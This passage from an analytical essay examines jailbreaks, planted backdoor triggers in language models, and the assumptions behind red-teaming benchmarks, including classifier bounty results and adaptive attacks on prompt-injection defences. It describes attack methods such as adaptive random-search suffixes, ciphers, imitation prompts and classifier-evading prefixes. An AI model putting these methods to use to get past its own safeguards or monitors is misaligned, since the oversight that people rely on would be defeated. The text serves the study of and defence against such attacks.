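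The unwanted answer can be as short as the word "Sure", even if the attacker used full harmful answers to plant the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tested eight planted backdoors. The success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% for triggers planted through human feedback, and from 47% to zero for a trigger that produced insecure code. This is good evidence that a consistent push towards compliance across requests is central to how triggers that suppress refusal work.

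BEEAR's search for a shift does not require a backdoor. Arditi and colleagues switched off refusal in ordinary models by removing a single direction, so the search would probably find an effective shift in an untampered model too. If universal suffixes cause a similar shift, BEEAR should also protect against them. Zeng and colleagues' results do not test this prediction because all eight of their attacks were planted backdoors.

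More recent defences have mostly addressed either jailbreaks or planted triggers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* retrains models to refuse while it suppresses their refusal direction, to simulate a worst-case jailbreak. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) extends latent training by drawing out a wider range of harmful answers, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks. The defence in *Shared Latent Structures* includes jailbreak triggers among its targets, but these are planted.

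A proper test would start with a model that has a planted jailbreak trigger and is vulnerable to GCG suffixes. Researchers would train one copy against the suffixes alone and then try the planted trigger. They would train a second copy against the trigger alone and then try the suffixes. Another planted trigger with an unrelated effect, such as answering in German, would serve as a control. If training against suffixes disabled the jailbreak trigger but not the German one, the suffixes and the jailbreak trigger would probably share a step in suppressing refusal. If both triggers stopped working, the training might have erased what the model learned from the poisoned data, as happened with the Gemini model's planted key.

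If a planted trigger still worked after the model was trained to resist jailbreak suffixes, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to recognise only the suffixes it saw in training. Researchers would also have to test new ones. The best evidence for separate mechanisms would be a defence that stops both old and new suffixes but leaves the planted trigger working.

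## What red-teaming benchmarks assume

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone exploits them. A red-teaming benchmark turns the attacks into a score, so that researchers can compare models, defences or methods of attack. Such benchmarks tend to make five assumptions:

1. Researchers can list the forbidden behaviours beforehand.
2. A judge can tell success from failure.
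3. The weakness is a string that a search can reach within a budget.
4. Success on separate requests is evidence about universal triggers.
5. If a search finds nothing, the model is robust.

### The same task as trigger detection

In the red-teaming track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants attacked Llama-2 chat models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The organisers listed 50 forbidden behaviours, such as writing a bomb threat, and asked for 50 varied prompts for each. For the smaller model, a team could use 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Each prompt therefore got an average of

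$$\frac{48 \times 3600}{50 \times 50} \approx 69 \text{ seconds}$$

Straznickas and colleagues, who entered both tracks, point out that this task has the same form as looking for planted triggers. Let $P$ be the inputs that contestants may use and $S$ the outputs that count as a success. In both tracks, contestants had to find many inputs $p$ for which

$$p \in P \quad \text{and} \quad M(p) \in S$$

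In trigger detection, $S$ contained one exact string, while in red-teaming it contained anything that would count as, for example, a bomb threat. GCG is useful for both tasks. The organisers also saw a connection between them, and NeurIPS describes the joint challenge as a way to promote research on hidden functionality in language models.

The resemblance is even closer for universal triggers. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, call the search for a planted universal trigger "nearly identical" to ordinary jailbreaking. They used random search for both tasks and had won the 2024 competition as team TML.

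The important difference is that the organisers of the detection track knew which triggers had been planted, so they could count how many each team missed. A red-teaming score counts the successful prompts a team found but not the ones it missed, because nobody has a full list of them.

### Listing the forbidden behaviours

In 2024, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT gave researchers shared sets of harmful requests, which made results easier to compare. But a test can only cover the behaviours on its list. Some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied had a trigger for writing insecure code, and such a model could pass a test about bomb threats even if the test included the trigger.

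The choice of questions matters even within one subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence for Anthropic's Claude models that uses separate classifiers to screen users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Red-teamers then tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over 30 of their reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest.

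Differences between subjects can be larger still. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards can have gaps even within a subject, with some models answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

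A longer list of requests reduces the chance that a few unusual ones decide the result, but it can still go out of date. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories to test Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that made a model find it today would give an attacker nothing new, because every scanner already detects it. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a list of behaviours can't distinguish them.

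### Judging the answers

The organisers of the 2023 track did not fully trust automatic judges. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), classifiers scored the entries and selected the top ten teams, but people then judged their entries to decide the prizes.

Later benchmarks tried to improve automatic scoring. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The StrongREJECT paper found that many published jailbreaks got models to comply in form but give worse answers than they would to a harmless prompt. HarmBench uses a trained classifier to check that an answer is harmful and not merely free of refusal phrases.

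The old shortcut of checking for an agreeable opening is even less reliable with newer models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, notes for a podcast with Adam Gleave of the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how OpenAI trains models to give a safe version of what the user asked for. Someone who asks how to build explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. FAR.AI therefore checks whether the model really complied, whether the answer serves the attacker's goal, and how many items it covers from a list written for that goal.

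Sharma and colleagues used a similar list, or rubric, for each question. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points as answers from a version of the model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training. Some red-teamers exploited this by rewording a question until it looked innocent, and others by getting very long answers that picked up points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the most successful attacks mainly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

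In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface*, three models voted on every apparent success, which can remove some false positives. The panel did not re-examine apparent failures, so it could not correct false negatives.

People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, while Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

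Zhu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking jailbroken models questions with known answers. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. A jailbreak that makes a model worse at these questions, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax, probably also makes it worse at helping with something harmful.

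Jailbreaks lowered the scores of stronger models much less. On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Much of the difference arose because stronger models were better at decoding ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used to disguise the request. GCG suffixes barely lowered any model's score, as we would expect if a suffix mainly stops the model from refusing and leaves its abilities intact.

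These results make it risky to assume that a jailbroken model will be too confused to help, but they may not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary test, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average when it worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

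### Searching within a budget

Sixty-nine seconds is little time for an automatic search. With its original settings, GCG takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 attempts for one 20-token suffix. Straznickas and colleagues had made their version much faster but still had trouble choosing a target for the search.

Searches for jailbreak strings usually optimize for an agreeable opening, because testing only for a successful jailbreak gives them little guidance. Changing one word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but earlier changes that brought the prompt closer to success may have had no visible effect. However, Llama-2 often refused even after it had begun the task, so a search can have a low success rate because its target was poor, even if an effective string exists.

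Comparisons between search methods can mislead for similar reasons. Straznickas and colleagues complain that researchers often compare a new method with a badly tuned version of GCG or count computation unfairly. In one paper, GCG and another method seemed to take about the same time, but GCG ran on a single graphics processor, while the other method also made many calls to GPT-4.

Andriushchenko and colleagues got much higher success rates by adapting the attack to each model. They wrote a prompt template, added a suffix from a random search, and often started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The table compares their results with the best that they cite from HarmBench:

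| Model | Best HarmBench result cited | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 100% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 38% | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 61% | 100% |

The two studies used different requests and judges, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure adaptation. The results for R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, are more informative. With the usual template, even the full suffix search worked on only 12% of requests. A prompt that included an example for the model to imitate worked on 90% without any search. Someone who tested only suffixes would have thought this model fairly safe.

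The third assumption can therefore fail even with unlimited time, because a successful attack may not involve adding a string to the request. A cipher, for example, rewrites the whole request. Gleave says that many of the most effective techniques aren't technical.

Some evaluators now report how much effort a jailbreak takes instead of setting a fixed budget. UK AISI tested two models released six months apart and found biological misuse jailbreaks for both. The first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new method.

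*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components and had software recombine them into new attacks. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none and estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000. These figures apply to an unskilled attacker with FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many effective jailbreaks.

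### From separate requests to a universal trigger

An attack success rate of 100% does not mean that one string works on every request. Suppose that researchers try a set of strings $T$ on $N$ requests. If they may use a different string for each request, the success rate is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{t \in T} J\big(q_i, M(q_i + t)\big)$$

If they have to use the same string throughout, it is

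$$U = \max_{t \in T} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(q_i, M(q_i + t)\big)$$

If each of 50 strings works on a different one of 50 requests, and on no others, $A$ is 100% but $U$ is only 2%. A high $A$ therefore doesn't show that a universal trigger exists. A low $A$ does rule out a strong universal trigger among the strings tried, because $U$ can't exceed $A$, but it doesn't rule one out among all possible strings.

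The 2023 track measured something like $A$, since contestants could write new prompts for every behaviour. Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured something like $A$, since they fitted each suffix to one request. They noticed that these suffixes often helped with other requests, which is some evidence of universality, but their success rates don't measure it.

Sharma and colleagues tested for universality directly. They define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful information for the vast majority of questions in a subject. They focus on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets stuck on one may not be able to continue. In a simplified model, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If a process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is

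$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten weapons questions. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. When answers had to match that model's detail, no report contained more than five.

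However, the defence was too strict for normal use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they tested that one with automatic attacks.

Evaluators still disagree about what "universal" should mean. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic's draft severity scale instead scores breadth by degree, as one of four factors. The other three are how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover.

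Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak covers any strategy, including one in which a person rewrites each question, so a universal jailbreak need not be a universal trigger. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that UK AISI announced in February 2026, is much closer to a trigger because it searches for a string that, when put before a request, keeps a classifier from blocking the request.

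Zhu and colleagues ran this search against Anthropic's classifiers and found 135 prefixes. They then added a randomly chosen prefix to each of 25 harmful biology prompts. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. Because the prefixes were chosen at random, their success can't come from careful matching to each prompt. However, a refusal can also get past a classifier, so these rates don't measure how often the model gave a harmful answer.

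Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prefix affects the classifier but not the chat model, which answers the question. If so, the natural backdoor is in the classifier. Tao and colleagues' definition fits a classifier better than a chat model, because a classifier has a right answer for each exchange and the prefix makes it give the wrong one.

### When a search finds nothing

Later tests of Anthropic's classifiers show how uncertain a negative result can be. The 2025 paper reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on the first generation found one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then compared that generation with three newer systems. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with half the detail an unguarded model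 would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

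Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote. The bounty results alone would have given a reader the wrong impression.

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one success. At the first generation's rate, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If successes are independent, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The final system may well be better, but these figures alone don't establish it.

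Defences that look strong against old attacks often fail against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose and tuned an attack for each defence, without limiting computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two of these defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for a user. They failed as little as 1% of the time against a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the time against an adaptive search. Participants in a competition of over 500 people also beat both defences, one 265 times and the other 178 times.

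Nasr and colleagues explain that researchers usually test a defence with prompts that worked on older models, or run a standard search such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Developers can block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. Testing with unlimited computing power is a reasonable way to find out whether a defence can fail, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

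Studies from 2026 report the same problem. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that stopped nearly all fixed attacks on HarmBench but failed about one time in three once the attacker could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on a fixed benchmark. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate across the whole benchmark might be lower.

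Fixed attacks can still show that a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks anyone can look up. MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much a model's safety score falls when testers add such jailbreaks. A small fall is little evidence that the model would resist new attacks. For prompt injection, Anthropic now also tests its models against adaptive attackers and in a live bug bounty.

Developers and evaluators have become more careful about how they report negative results. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but added that someone probably would. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic claims only that it found no evidence of a jailbreak at the top of its severity scale. FAR.AI warns that its own failure to break Fable 5 is "not a certificate of safety". UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

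### Using planted triggers to calibrate a search

A failed search is more informative if we know how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. To measure this, researchers could plant universal triggers in copies of a model and give the copies to a team that doesn't know the strings. The share of copies in which the team finds a trigger is the search's detection rate, $d$.

Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a universal trigger before anyone searches it. If the search never reports a trigger that isn't there, the chance after a failed search is

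$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 90% and $d$ is 42%, the rate at which Hughes and colleagues' best method recovered planted triggers. Out of 1,000 models, 900 would have a universal trigger, and the search would miss it in 522 of them. It would also find nothing in the 100 models without one. So after a failed search, the chance that a model has a trigger is 522 out of 622, or about 84%, only slightly below the 90% we assumed before the search.

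If the search had a detection rate of 97%, it would miss only 27 of the 900. The chance that a model has a universal trigger after a failed search would then be 27 out of 127, or about 21%. Even a very good search leaves considerable doubt when universal triggers are common to begin with.

Measuring such a high rate would take many models with planted triggers. Suppose a search succeeded on all five models in a competition like the one in 2024. We could say with 95% confidence only that its detection rate was at least 55%. At a rate of 55%, a failed search would still leave an 80% chance of a trigger. To show a rate of at least 97% with the same confidence, the search would have to succeed on 99 models in a row.

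Researchers would also have to decide what counts as finding a trigger. The 42% figure is the rate of recovering the exact planted string, but a developer wants to know whether any universal trigger exists. Counting other jailbreaks as successes would make sense only if they worked across requests and did not result from damage caused by planting the trigger.

Planted triggers can also show how close a search came, as they did in the 2024 competition. But a test that uses them to calibrate searches for natural triggers should exclude the winning team's method of comparing token embeddings, because natural triggers probably leave no trace in the embeddings.

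The main assumption in applying the detection rate to natural triggers is that they are as easy to find as planted ones. They might be harder to find because nobody has strengthened them through training, or easier because a model could have many of them and the search needs to find only one. If a search finds 97% of planted triggers but only 42% of natural ones, the chance that a model has a natural trigger after a failed search is 84%, not the 21% calculated from the detection rate for planted triggers.

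Researchers could partly check this by testing a search on models in which someone else has already found a natural universal trigger. The classifiers that Boundary Point Jailbreaking defeated would be good candidates. But at least one search has already found these triggers, so the detection rate would probably still overestimate how often a search finds the triggers nobody has found yet.
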